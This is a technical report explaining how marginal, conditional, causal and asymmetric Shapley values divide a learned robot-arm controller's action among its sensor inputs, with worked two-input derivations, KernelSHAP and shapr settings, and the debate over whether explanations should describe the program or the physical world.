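# Causal and marginal Shapley values for explaining the actions of a learned controller

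## How a controller's action is divided among its inputs

A Shapley attribution explains one output of a model by dividing it among the model's inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule for the division in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Machine-learning researchers later applied the rule to models, treating the inputs as the players and the output as the payoff. Engineers have since applied it to controllers learned by trial and error. A controller's output is an action, such as an elbow movement of 0.3 radians, and the attribution gives the part of that movement due to each sensor reading.

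To find an input's contribution, we compare the action with and without knowledge of that input. This requires substitute values for the inputs treated as unknown, and the rule leaves open how to choose them. Marginal Shapley values use substitutes drawn as if the unknown inputs were independent of the known ones. Causal Shapley values use the values that the physical system would produce if someone set the known inputs to their present values. The two methods can divide the same action quite differently.

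### Policies and features

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is a policy, a function that takes a description of the present situation, called the state, and returns an action. Reinforcement learning produces the policy by letting a program, the agent, act in its surroundings and rewarding good results. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) represents each state as a list of features and distinguishes deterministic policies, which map a state to one action, from stochastic policies, which map it to a probability for every action.

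Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) point out in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* that a policy is much the same as what control engineers call a controller. Their controller moves a lever with a small robot arm. It reads eight features (three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distance to the lever, and the lever's present and desired angles) and returns four numbers, one for each joint and one for the gripper. Each output gets its own attribution.

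The quantity to divide is therefore the action, or a closely related quantity if the policy is stochastic. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) divide the probability of the chosen action when actions are discrete, and the average action when they are continuous. They explain how well the action turns out separately. In their example, a self-driving vehicle follows road signs. The sign at the first junction makes it turn right, so the sign has a large share in the action. But the sign has no share in the distance travelled, because the left-hand route is just as long.

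A controller's input features are rarely independent. Some are related by physics. For example, a robot's joint angles determine its gripper's position, and therefore the gripper's distance from any stationary object. Others are related because the controller's actions influence which states occur. If a policy closes the gripper only near the lever, the gripper will be closed at short distances and open at long ones in recordings of that policy, although no mechanism in the arm links gripper opening to distance. A different policy on the same arm would produce a different pattern.

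The vehicle example from Beechey and colleagues is an extreme case of dependence between inputs. The vehicle passes two signs on its route, one that points right with 10 miles to go and one that points left with 2 miles to go. Direction and distance therefore determine each other, and a sign that points right with 2 miles to go never occurs.

### The Shapley value

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a bill needs a majority, so no party can pass a bill alone but any two can. If the parties declare their support one after another, the second always completes the majority and so contributes 1, while the other two contribute nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite the difference in seats.

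For a model, replace the parties with the features N = {1, …, n}, and write v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The function v is the value function. (Reinforcement learning has its own "value function", the reward an agent can expect from a state, which has nothing to do with this one.) The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could become known:

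φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of the n! feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known.

Four properties single this formula out:

- Efficiency: the Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the actual output and the output expected when nothing is known.
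- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features receive the same value.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which starts with simple games whose value is 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. The null-player property gives players outside T a share of 0, and symmetry and efficiency then give each member 1/|T|. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares for all of them. Beechey and colleagues state that the null-player property follows from the other three. This cannot be right as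 stated, because a rule that gives every feature an equal share of the total is efficient, linear and symmetric, but also gives null players a share.

Shapley values can be read as a division of the action among its inputs because they satisfy efficiency. The action f(x) in state x equals φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ exactly, where φ₀ is the average output and φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i. A negative φᵢ means that feature i lowered the action.

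All four properties, however, concern only v, not the network it summarises. A feature that the network ignores can still change v if knowing its value changes one's guess about features the network does use. The uniqueness theorem holds for every choice of v, so it does not help in choosing one.

### Running a policy with an input missing

A trained network computes its output from a complete set of input values. An eight-input policy cannot run on seven inputs, so the network alone does not define v(S) when S omits any input.

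The usual way to remove features from a network's input is to run the network many times with different values in their place and average the outputs. Beechey and colleagues reject two alternatives for policies. One is to train a separate model for every subset of features, as an older method did for linear models. An agent that learns with half its sensors missing may never settle on a policy, and if it does, it has solved a different problem from the original agent's. They also reject using a fixed placeholder, such as zero, because a network trained without the placeholder has not learned to treat it as a missing value. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, as ways of simulating feature removal, and treats how a method removes features as a separate choice from how it summarizes their influence.

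The vehicle's first junction illustrates how much the choice matters. Two hypothetical vehicles are both certain to turn right when they can read the whole sign. Vehicle A follows the arrow and picks a direction at random if it cannot see the arrow. Vehicle B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the 10-mile distance, and picks at random only when it sees neither. For the probability of turning right, the arrow has a Shapley value of 0.5 in vehicle A and the distance has a value of zero. In vehicle B, each has a value of 0.25. The difference comes entirely from what the vehicles do with partial information, which someone has to stipulate for a real policy.

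Three stipulations matter here. In each, f is the policy, x the state under explanation, and a capital X a state drawn at random:

- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], where X_rest follows its overall distribution, whatever x_S may be;
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], where the unknown features follow their distribution among states in which the known ones have their present values;
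- causal: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ], where the unknown features follow the distribution they would have after someone set the known ones.

("Marginal" refers here to the marginal distribution of the unknown features. It has no connection with the "marginal contribution" v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which occurs in every Shapley value.)

The distributions come from background data, a collection of recorded states. For a controller, the natural choice is a log of its own operation. Remman and colleagues ran their trained agent and recorded the states it encountered. Beechey and colleagues use the theoretical counterpart, the long-run frequency with which an agent following the policy is in each state. In both cases, the baseline for the attribution, φ₀, is the policy's average output over the states it tends to visit.

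*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) describes the two averages in terms of the rows of such a table. The conditional average uses only the rows in which the known features have their present values. The marginal average uses every row, but replaces the known features in each with their present values. Because the unknown features in a row stay together, the marginal average preserves their dependence on one another and loses only their dependence on the known features.

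Overwriting can produce rows that could never occur. Rozenfeld's example is a person younger than 16 with a driving licence, and for the vehicle it would be the sign that points right with 2 miles to go. A network will return a number for such a row, but its training did not determine what that number should be. The conditional average avoids such rows, but with continuous measurements hardly any row matches exactly, so it requires a statistical model of how the features vary together. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) fit a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the training data, and they note that sampling from it can take considerably more computation than marginal sampling.

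### KernelSHAP

The exact formula requires v(S) for every subset, which means 2ⁿ values. Eight features give 256 values, which is manageable even though each is an average over many runs of the network. Sarpong and Commey judge exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced together with the name SHAP, turns the task into a regression. It represents each subset as a string z of ones (known) and zeros (unknown), and estimates v(z) by filling the gaps from background data. It then fits the line φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ to these estimates by weighted least squares. The weight on a subset with k known features is

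(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With eight features, a subset with one known feature has a weight of 0.125 and a subset with four has 0.00625, a twentieth of that. Nearly empty and nearly full subsets count most, since they show most plainly what one feature does alone or what the output loses without it. For the empty and the full subset the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the fitted line must pass through both points exactly, which secures efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit over all subsets returns the Shapley values themselves, and with many features one fits to a sample of subsets instead.

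The regression works with any value function, and KernelSHAP normally uses the marginal one. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values through the conditional average, then replaced it with the marginal average, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. The step that fills in absent features is separate from the regression, so one can change that step alone. Heskes and colleagues did this for causal values by adapting the sampling step of an existing package, and Remman and colleagues ported that version to Python.

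### Observing and setting

The causal value function contains do(X = x), a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It represents an intervention that sets X to x from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the intervention deletes every arrow into X and leaves the others in place. Conditioning on X = x, by contrast, represents only observing that X has the value x.

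Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference between observing a feature and setting it, using three features that share a hidden cause. Observing the first feature gives information about the hidden cause, and through it about the other two, but setting the first feature gives no such information, so the other two keep their distribution.

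Two correlated features, X₁ and X₂, can be causally related in four ways, which Heskes and colleagues illustrate with everyday examples. Two of these, the "chain" and the "fork", get their names from a diagram that also includes the predicted output. In the chain, X₁ affects X₂, which affects the output. In the fork, X₂ affects both X₁ and the output.

| Relation | Example | Does setting X₁ change X₂? | Does setting X₂ change X₁? |
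|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X₁ season, X₂ temperature; output: bicycle rentals | Yes | No |
| Fork | X₁ temperature, X₂ season; output: hotel occupancy | No | Yes |
| Hidden common cause | X₁ obesity, X₂ sleep apnoea, both due to a genetic predisposition; output: hours of sleep | No | No |
| Mutual influence | X₁ obesity, X₂ sleep apnoea, each acting on the other; output: hours of sleep | Yes | Yes |

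Heskes and colleagues construct the four cases so that X₁ and X₂ have the same joint distribution in each, so a log of the two features, however long, would look the same in every case. Marginal and conditional values can be computed from the log alone, but for causal values the user must also specify the direction of influence. This is normally done with a causal ordering, which is a list of groups of features in which earlier groups may cause later ones. For each group, the user must also state whether its features are correlated through a hidden common cause or through mutual influence.

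### An arm with two inputs

A simplified version of the lever task has two features: the angle q of an arm's single joint and the distance d from the arm's gripper to a lever. The policy takes both as inputs and returns a joint movement a = f(q, d). Bending the joint moves the gripper, so q affects d, but it does not fully determine d because the lever's position varies.

At any single instant, the joint influences the distance, but the distance does not influence the joint. Turning the joint changes the distance, while sliding the lever along the bench changes the distance without moving the joint. This is the chain relation, except that the policy also reads q directly.

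Two features make four subsets. With neither known, v is the policy's average action, and with both known it is the action actually taken, so all three kinds of Shapley value agree on these two. They can differ only in how they fill the single gap in the other two subsets:

| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| q known, d missing | Any recorded distance | Distances recorded at this angle | Distances that this angle would bring about |
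| d known, q missing | Any recorded angle | Angles recorded at this distance | Any recorded angle |

If the arm's geometry is the only link between the two features, the conditional and causal entries in the upper row are equal. The derivation includes the numbers.

### What "interventional" means in SHAP software

There are two ways to set q to half a radian. One is to turn the joint, which moves the gripper and changes the distance sensor's reading. The other is to overwrite the joint sensor's value before it reaches the network, without moving the arm, so the distance reading stays the same.

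Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the second. They distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs that a program receives, and apply the do-operator to the inputs. Since overwriting one input does not affect the others, the expectation under do(X_S = x_S) equals the marginal average, which can be computed without knowing how the features influence each other in the world. This is why marginal Shapley values are called "interventional". Heskes and colleagues reject this distinction and apply the do-operator to the features in the world. Because the name "interventional" was already in use, they called their version "causal".

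Marginal values are still called by their older label, "interventional". Rozenfeld gives "interventional" and "observational" as the alternative names for marginal and conditional values, and Sarpong and Commey write "marginal (interventional) value". TreeSHAP, the variant of SHAP for models made of decision trees, has an "interventional" setting that computes marginal values by averaging over a reference dataset. An engineer who selects that setting to learn what moving a joint would do gets values computed as if the joint had no effect on the distance.

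## Where the two attributions diverge: the derivation

For the two-input arm, we can calculate by hand how much the joint angle's attribution changes when we ignore the joint's effect on the distance. In the state worked through below, the joint angle's marginal Shapley value is −0.5 and its causal Shapley value is 0. Neither equals the +0.5 by which the action would change on average if someone turned the joint to that angle.

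### Three distributions for the missing inputs

All three value functions have the same form:

v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, x_rest) p(x_rest) dx_rest

They differ only in the distribution p:

| Value function | Distribution p of the unknown features | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(X_rest) | Background data |
| Conditional | P(X_rest given X_S = x_S) | Background data and a model of how the features vary together |
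| Causal | P(X_rest given do(X_S = x_S)) | The same, and a causal ordering |

If the features neither affect one another nor correlate, the three distributions coincide and so do the attributions.

In any one order, the features' contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), because each step starts from the value where the previous one ended. Efficiency therefore holds for each order and for any weighted average of orders.

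### The arm in numbers

The arm's policy returns a = −0.5q + 2d, where q is the joint angle and d is the distance from gripper to lever, both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. Increasing the joint angle moves the gripper away from the lever. At angle q the distance averages 0.5q, and the rest of its variation comes from the lever's changing position. If the two inputs are jointly Gaussian, their correlation is 0.5, and the angle averages 0.5d among states with distance d.

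In the state under explanation, q = 1 and d = 0.8. The action is −0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1. The average action is 0, so the two attributions have to add up to 1.1. The value functions are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q only | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d only | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| q and d | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When only q is known, v is −0.5 plus twice the average distance. Marginal sampling uses the overall average distance, which is 0, so its entry is −0.5. At an angle of 1, the distance averages 0.5 whether we observe that angle or set it, so the conditional and causal entries are both −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5.

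When only the distance d is known, v is 1.6 minus half the average angle. The angle averages 0.4 among recorded states with a distance of 0.8, so the conditional value is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. Setting the distance to 0.8, for instance by sliding the lever, does not move the joint. The average angle stays at 0, so the causal and marginal values are both 1.6.

There are only two orders, so the Shapley value of q is the average of its contribution when it comes first and its contribution when it comes second:

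φ_q = ½ [ v({q}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({q, d}) − v({d}) ]

- Marginal: ½ (−0.5 − 0) + ½ (1.1 − 1.6) = −0.5
- Conditional: ½ (0.5 − 0) + ½ (1.1 − 1.4) = 0.1
- Causal: ½ (0.5 − 0) + ½ (1.1 − 1.6) = 0

The distance receives the rest of the 1.1, which is 1.6, 1.0 and 1.1 respectively. The angle's share is therefore negative under the first method, positive under the second and zero under the third.

Rozenfeld's closed formula for the conditional values of a linear model with two standardised inputs confirms the conditional result. With correlation ρ and coefficients β_q and β_d, the angle's value is β_q q + (ρ/2)(β_d q − β_q d). For the arm, this is −0.5 + 0.25 × (2 + 0.4) = 0.1.

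### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split every contribution into a direct and an indirect part. Take one order, and let S be the features before i and "rest" the features after it. Two things change when i becomes known. The policy receives the actual value x_i where it previously received random ones, and the remaining features shift to the distribution that results from setting i. The split comes from making these changes one at a time:

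- A = E[ f(x_S, X_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S) ]
- B = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S) ]
- C = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i) ]

A is the value before i becomes known, and C is the value afterwards. The contribution, C − A, is the sum of the direct effect, B − A, and the indirect effect, C − B. For the arm's joint, B corresponds to overwriting the sensor's value on its way to the network, and C corresponds to turning the joint itself. Averaging each effect over all orders gives the direct and indirect parts of the Shapley value.

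For marginal values, X_rest has the distribution P(X_rest) in all three lines, whatever the known features are. B and C are therefore averages of the same function over the same distribution, so their difference is zero. This is true for any policy, linear or not, however strongly the features depend on one another.

For a linear policy the two parts have simple formulas. The direct effect of i is its coefficient times the gap between x_i and the value expected before i became known. The indirect effect is the sum, over the features still unknown, of each one's coefficient times the shift in its expected value. Applied to the arm's causal values, this gives:

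| Order | Feature | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, then d | q | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| q, then d | d | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| d, then q | d | +1.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
| d, then q | q | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | q | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Average | d | +1.1 | 0 | +1.1 |

When q comes first, the angle directly lowers the action by 0.5. Setting it also moves the expected distance from 0 to 0.5, which raises the action by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Adding d then replaces the expected distance of 0.5 with the actual 0.8, which raises the action by another 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. When d comes first, it replaces an expected distance of 0 with 0.8 and raises the action by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Setting the angle then only lowers the action by 0.5, because the distance is already fixed.

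The causal value of zero for q is therefore the sum of −0.5 and +0.5. An angle would also have a causal value of zero if the policy ignored it and the joint had no influence on the distance, so the total alone does not distinguish these two cases.

The table also shows that a causal value is not always the marginal value plus an indirect effect. It is for q, but the direct part for d is 1.1, while its marginal value is 1.6. The direct part is smaller because, in half of the orders, the angle is set before the distance and already accounts for part of it.

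Conditional values split into direct and indirect parts in the same way, but they are based on observing a feature's value instead of setting it. The angle's 0.1 is the sum of −0.4 direct and +0.5 indirect, and the distance's 1.0 is the sum of +1.1 direct and −0.1 indirect. The −0.1 arises because an above-average distance is evidence of an above-average angle, and a larger angle lowers the expected action. It doesn't correspond to any physical process in the arm, since the distance does not move the joint.

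Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, object that conditional and causal Shapley values both combine direct and indirect contributions into one number. In their example, a signal X drives an intermediate variable M, which drives an outcome Y. The best prediction of Y from X and M is M. Both inputs average 0.5, and when both are 1 they receive 0.25 each, although X acts only through M. The objection is correct about the totals, but splitting the causal values as above recovers the distinction, because the 0.25 for X is entirely indirect and the 0.25 for M is entirely direct.

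### Why the causal value is not the effect of turning the joint

The full effect of setting q to 1 is v({q}) − v(∅) = +0.5, the sum of a direct effect of −0.5 and an indirect effect of +1.0 through the distance d. The causal Shapley value includes all of the direct effect but only half of the indirect effect, because in half of the orders d is set before q, and q can then no longer change it.

The halving follows from efficiency. Setting q alone raises the average action by 0.5, and setting d alone raises it by 1.6. The sum is 2.1, but the action is only 1.1. The surplus of 1.0 is the indirect effect of the angle q through the distance d, which is counted in both increases. With two features, the Shapley value deducts half of the surplus from each, leaving 0 for q and 1.1 for d.

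*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes causal effects from attributions, using a model that predicts heart attack risk from body-mass index and sleep duration. For one individual, the average causal effects of the two inputs add up to a 9% increase in risk, but the model's prediction may rise by 11% if the inputs reinforce each other. An attribution has to divide the 11%, for example into 6.5% and 4.5%. The mismatch in this example comes from an interaction inside the model. The arm's policy has no interaction, so its mismatch comes entirely from one input's influence on the other.

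The difference is clearer when the link between the arm's inputs is weaker. Suppose the distance averaged 0.25q at angle q. Setting q to 1 would then have a direct effect of −0.5 and an indirect effect of +0.5, leaving the average action unchanged. The causal Shapley value would still be −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.

The original cause gets an even smaller share when its influence passes through several inputs. Suppose the joint angle affects the gripper's height, the height affects the distance, and the angle affects the distance only through the height. The policy takes all three as inputs but uses only the distance. The angle then gets credit only when it becomes known before the other two, which happens in a third of the orders. To get a joint's full effect, one can calculate v({q}) − v(∅) with the same causal sampling, without averaging over orders.

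### Asymmetric values

Another way to give a cause its full indirect effect is to drop the orders in which the effect becomes known before the cause. Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed this method, called asymmetric Shapley values, in 2019, using conditional averages. Heskes and colleagues combine the same restriction with causal averages.

For the arm, this leaves only the order with q before d, so the asymmetric causal values are 0.5 for the angle and 0.6 for the distance. The angle's value now equals the full effect of setting it. The distance's value reflects only the 0.3 by which the distance exceeds what is expected at this angle.

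The different treatment of indirect effects is easiest to see with a policy that ignores the angle altogether, a = 2d. The values for (q, d) would then be:

- marginal: (0, 1.6), a pattern that Heskes and colleagues call "direct";
- causal: (0.5, 1.1), which they call "evenly split";
- asymmetric causal: (1.0, 0.6), which they call "root cause".

Whether an input that the policy ignores should get credit at all is a matter of dispute.

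Heskes and colleagues found the same differences in a model they trained to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, which is low for October and high for December, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Marginal values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season, and causal values attributed them to both season and temperature.

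Asymmetric Shapley values keep efficiency, linearity and the null-player property but lose symmetry, which makes them sensitive to causal links of zero strength, as an XOR test shows. Heskes and colleagues suggest that these values may still be preferable when causes clearly precede their effects in time. That condition is hard to apply to an arm at a single instant, because turning the joint changes the distance at almost the same moment.

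### The same log under other causal assumptions

All the causal values so far assume that the angle affects the distance and not the reverse. The log of angles and distances would look the same under the other three relations in the previous section, so we can keep every number in the example and change only the assumed cause. The entries below are the values for (q, d):

| Assumed relation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
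|---|---|---|---|---|
| q affects d | (−0.5, 1.6) | (0.1, 1.0) | (0, 1.1) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| d affects q | (−0.5, 1.6) | (0.1, 1.0) | (−0.4, 1.5) | (−0.3, 1.4) |
| Hidden common cause | (−0.5, 1.6) | (0.1, 1.0) | (−0.5, 1.6) | (−0.5, 1.6) |
| Mutual influence | (−0.5, 1.6) | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.1, 1.0) |

Suppose first that a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation. Setting q then leaves the average distance at 0, and setting d leaves the average angle at 0. This gives v({q}) = −0.5 and v({d}) = 1.6, as for marginal values, so the attributions are the same.

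Under mutual influence, each input acts on the other until both settle. Setting q to 1 moves the average distance to 0.5, and setting d to 0.8 moves the average angle to 0.4. Conditioning on the log gives the same averages, so the causal values equal the conditional ones. Asymmetric values match the symmetric ones in both cases because neither input comes before the other in the causal ordering, so both orders remain.

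The row in which d affects q shows the values a user of the real arm would get if they assumed the wrong causal direction. In that row, v({q}) = −0.5 and v({d}) = 1.4, and the angle's causal value is −0.4 instead of 0.

Rozenfeld shows that the conditional values are the average of the attributions for two opposite causal arrows. He calls these attributions causal Shapley values, but this report calls them asymmetric values because his formulas use a single order for each arrow. In the arm example, the conditional values are 0.1, the average of 0.5 and −0.3, and 1.0, the average of 0.6 and 1.4.

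### From a causal ordering to samples

With more features, calculating causal values requires a general way to find P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)). A complete causal model would give this distribution, but users seldom have such a model. The method of Heskes and colleagues needs only the causal ordering of the features and, for each group with more than one member, the user's choice between a hidden common cause ("confounding") and mutual influence. Together these define a causal chain graph.

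Their Theorem 1 then expresses the effect of an intervention through ordinary conditional distributions. Write U for the unknown members of a group and K for its known members:

P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = ∏ over confounded groups of P(U | earlier groups) × ∏ over mutual-influence groups of P(U | earlier groups, K)

"Earlier groups" here covers both their known features, fixed at the observed values, and their unknown features. A group's own known features enter its factor only under mutual influence. Features from later groups do not enter it.

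The proof applies Pearl's rules for the do-operator to one group at a time:

1. Setting a feature in a later group does not change an earlier one, so those interventions drop out.
2. For features in earlier groups, setting a value has the same consequences for the present group as observing it, so ordinary conditioning can replace the do-operator.
3. Within the group, setting one member leaves the others alone if a hidden common cause links them. If they influence one another, setting a member has the same consequences as observing it.

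The replacement in step 2 is valid only if the chain graph describes the groups correctly. If a hidden cause acts on features in two different groups, setting the earlier feature is no longer equivalent to observing it, so the formula gives the wrong distribution.

For any number of features, if all of them form one group with confounding, the formula reduces to P(X_rest) and the causal values equal the marginal ones. If they form one group with mutual influence, it reduces to P(X_rest | X_S = x_S) and the causal values equal the conditional ones. Someone who uses marginal or conditional values can therefore check whether the corresponding causal diagram is plausible for the system.

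### Sampling group by group

Because the formula is a product in causal order, a program can fill in the missing features one group at a time. The bicycle model serves as an example. Heskes and colleagues put its seven features into three groups. The first contains the trend (the number of days since January 2011). The second contains two season variables, the cosine and sine of the position in the year, with confounding. The third contains temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity, with mutual influence. Suppose only the cosine and the temperature are known. One draw then proceeds as follows:

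1. Draw a trend value from its overall distribution.
2. Draw the sine from its distribution given that trend. The known cosine plays no part, because the group is confounded.
3. Draw perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity given the trend, both season variables and the known temperature.
4. Run the model on the completed row.

Averaging the output over many draws estimates v(S). Repeating this for every subset, or a sample of subsets, gives the values used in the KernelSHAP regression.

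Step 2 can produce sine and cosine values that match no date, because the squares of a date's sine and cosine must add up to 1. Causal sampling can therefore give a model impossible inputs, much as marginal sampling does. The risk depends on which features share a group and on how the user explains their correlation.

The pseudocode that Heskes and colleagues publish also departs from their theorem in how it handles a confounded group. It draws each unknown feature separately, given the earlier groups, while the theorem keeps the joint distribution of the unknown features. Separate draws lose the correlation that features with a hidden common cause still have when none of them has been set. This loss does not change the average output of a linear policy, but it can change the average output of a neural network.

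The conditional distributions for these draws come from the Gaussian that Heskes and colleagues fit to the data. If it has mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the unknown features u given known values x_k are again Gaussian, with

- mean μ_u + Σ_uk Σ_kk⁻¹ (x_k − μ_k)
- covariance Σ_uu − Σ_uk Σ_kk⁻¹ Σ_ku

At q = 1, the arm's distance has mean 0.5 and variance 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A Gaussian can represent only linear relations between features. A real arm's gripper position depends on sines and cosines of its joint angles, so the Gaussian fits less well as the range of movement grows.

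### Cost

Eight features have 254 subsets that are neither empty nor full. With 1,000 draws per subset, explaining one state takes 254,000 runs of the network for either causal or marginal values. Causal values take more computation than marginal ones because they require preparing and sampling a conditional distribution for each subset. According to Heskes and colleagues, existing code for conditional values generalises to causal ones without additional computational complexity.

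Splitting the values into direct and indirect parts requires more network runs but no more sampling. The draws for subset S already contain values for every unknown feature. A program obtains the intermediate quantity B for feature i by overwriting that feature with x_i in the same draws and running the network again. Eight features have 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 combinations of a subset and a feature outside it, so the split requires several times as many network runs as the totals.

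Asymmetric values take less computation because they leave out every subset that contains an effect without its causes. Olsen points out in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* that the number of subsets grows with the size of the largest group instead of the total number of features. For the bicycle model, only 20 of the 128 subsets remain.

### Current software

For their experiments, Heskes and colleagues adapted an early version of shapr, a package for the statistical language R. Their adaptation could sample only from Gaussian distributions. According to Olsen's guide, shapr can now calculate causal values with several other models of the features, including methods based on decision trees and neural networks. On the official *shapr* page, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues give the version as 1.1.0 and date the guide's latest update to 14 September 2026. A Python wrapper called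 pyshapr is also available.

Three settings select the kind of attribution. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, in *Package 'shapr'*, the manual for version 1.1.0, define them together with their defaults, and Olsen tabulates the combinations:

| Shapley values | `asymmetric` | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | FALSE | None | TRUE |
| Conditional (default) | FALSE | None | None |
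| Causal | FALSE | List of groups | TRUE or FALSE for each group |
| Asymmetric conditional | TRUE | List of groups | None |
| Asymmetric causal | TRUE | List of groups | TRUE or FALSE for each group |

Causal values do not work with shapr's regression methods, which estimate v(S) directly and draw no substitute values.

A causal ordering has no effect on the symmetric values unless the user also sets `confounding`. For the two-input arm, TRUE and FALSE give the same values because each group has one member. But a user who lists q before d and leaves `confounding` empty gets the conditional values, 0.1 and 1.0, instead of the causal values, 0 and 1.1.

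## The dispute over which question an explanation should answer

Suppose the policy of the two-input arm receives the joint angle as an input, but its action depends only on the distance. Overwriting the angle's reading then does not change the action, but turning the joint changes the distance, which changes the action. Advocates of marginal values think an explanation should report the effect of overwriting the reading, while advocates of causal values think it should report the effect of turning the joint.

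### The case for explaining the program

Janzing and colleagues want to explain the program, so they apply the do-operator to its inputs and not to the true features. They argue that marginal sampling is the correct causal account of the program because overwriting one input does not change the others.

Lundberg and Lee used the marginal average in KernelSHAP only as an approximation to the conditional average. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the marginal average is the correct quantity, and estimating the conditional average more accurately makes the explanation worse.

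Their main example is a program that ignores one of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal to each other. The share of x₂ is

φ₂ = ½ [ v({2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({1}) ]

The second bracket is x₁ − x₁ = 0 under every method, and v(∅) is always 1/2. Everything depends on v({2}), the expected output when only the unused input is known:

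| Method | v({2}) | Share of x₂ | Share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 | x₁ − 1/2 |
| Conditional | x₂ | x₁/2 − 1/4 | x₁/2 − 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | x₂ | x₁/2 − 1/4 | x₁/2 − 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 | 0 | x₁ − 1/2 |

When both inputs are 1, conditional values give the unused input 0.25 out of a total of 0.5. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a non-zero conditional value is not evidence that the program depends on the feature. This is a serious defect for someone debugging the program.

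The two causal rows extend their example. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, so causal values credit the unused input x₂ exactly as conditional values do. Asymmetric causal values always place x₂ first, so x₂ receives the whole x₁ − 1/2 and x₁, the only input the program uses, receives nothing.

The objection also applies to causal values, but only when the unused input influences the used one. Splitting the values into direct and indirect effects also weakens the objection. Overwriting an input that the program ignores has no effect in any ordering of the inputs, so its direct part is zero and all of its credit is indirect.

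A feature can affect the output and still have a Shapley value of zero. *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature with no causal effect has a causal Shapley value of zero, but the converse fails because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Similarly, in a linear policy, a feature at its average has a marginal Shapley value of zero however large its coefficient. Janzing and colleagues accept this result because such a feature does not move the output away from the average output.

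### The case for explaining the world

Heskes and colleagues apply the do-operator to the true features. They criticize marginal values for leaving out root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects the outcome mainly through other measured features. People who ask why something happened usually want to know about such causes.

They support this with norm theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller propose that people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. In a Shapley value, the distribution of the unknown features determines what counts as normal. In the derivation's example, the arm is at an angle of 1 and a distance of 0.8. Marginal sampling compares that distance with the overall average of 0, even when the angle is known. But the average distance at this angle is 0.5, so a person who knows how the arm works would find only the extra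 0.3 unusual.

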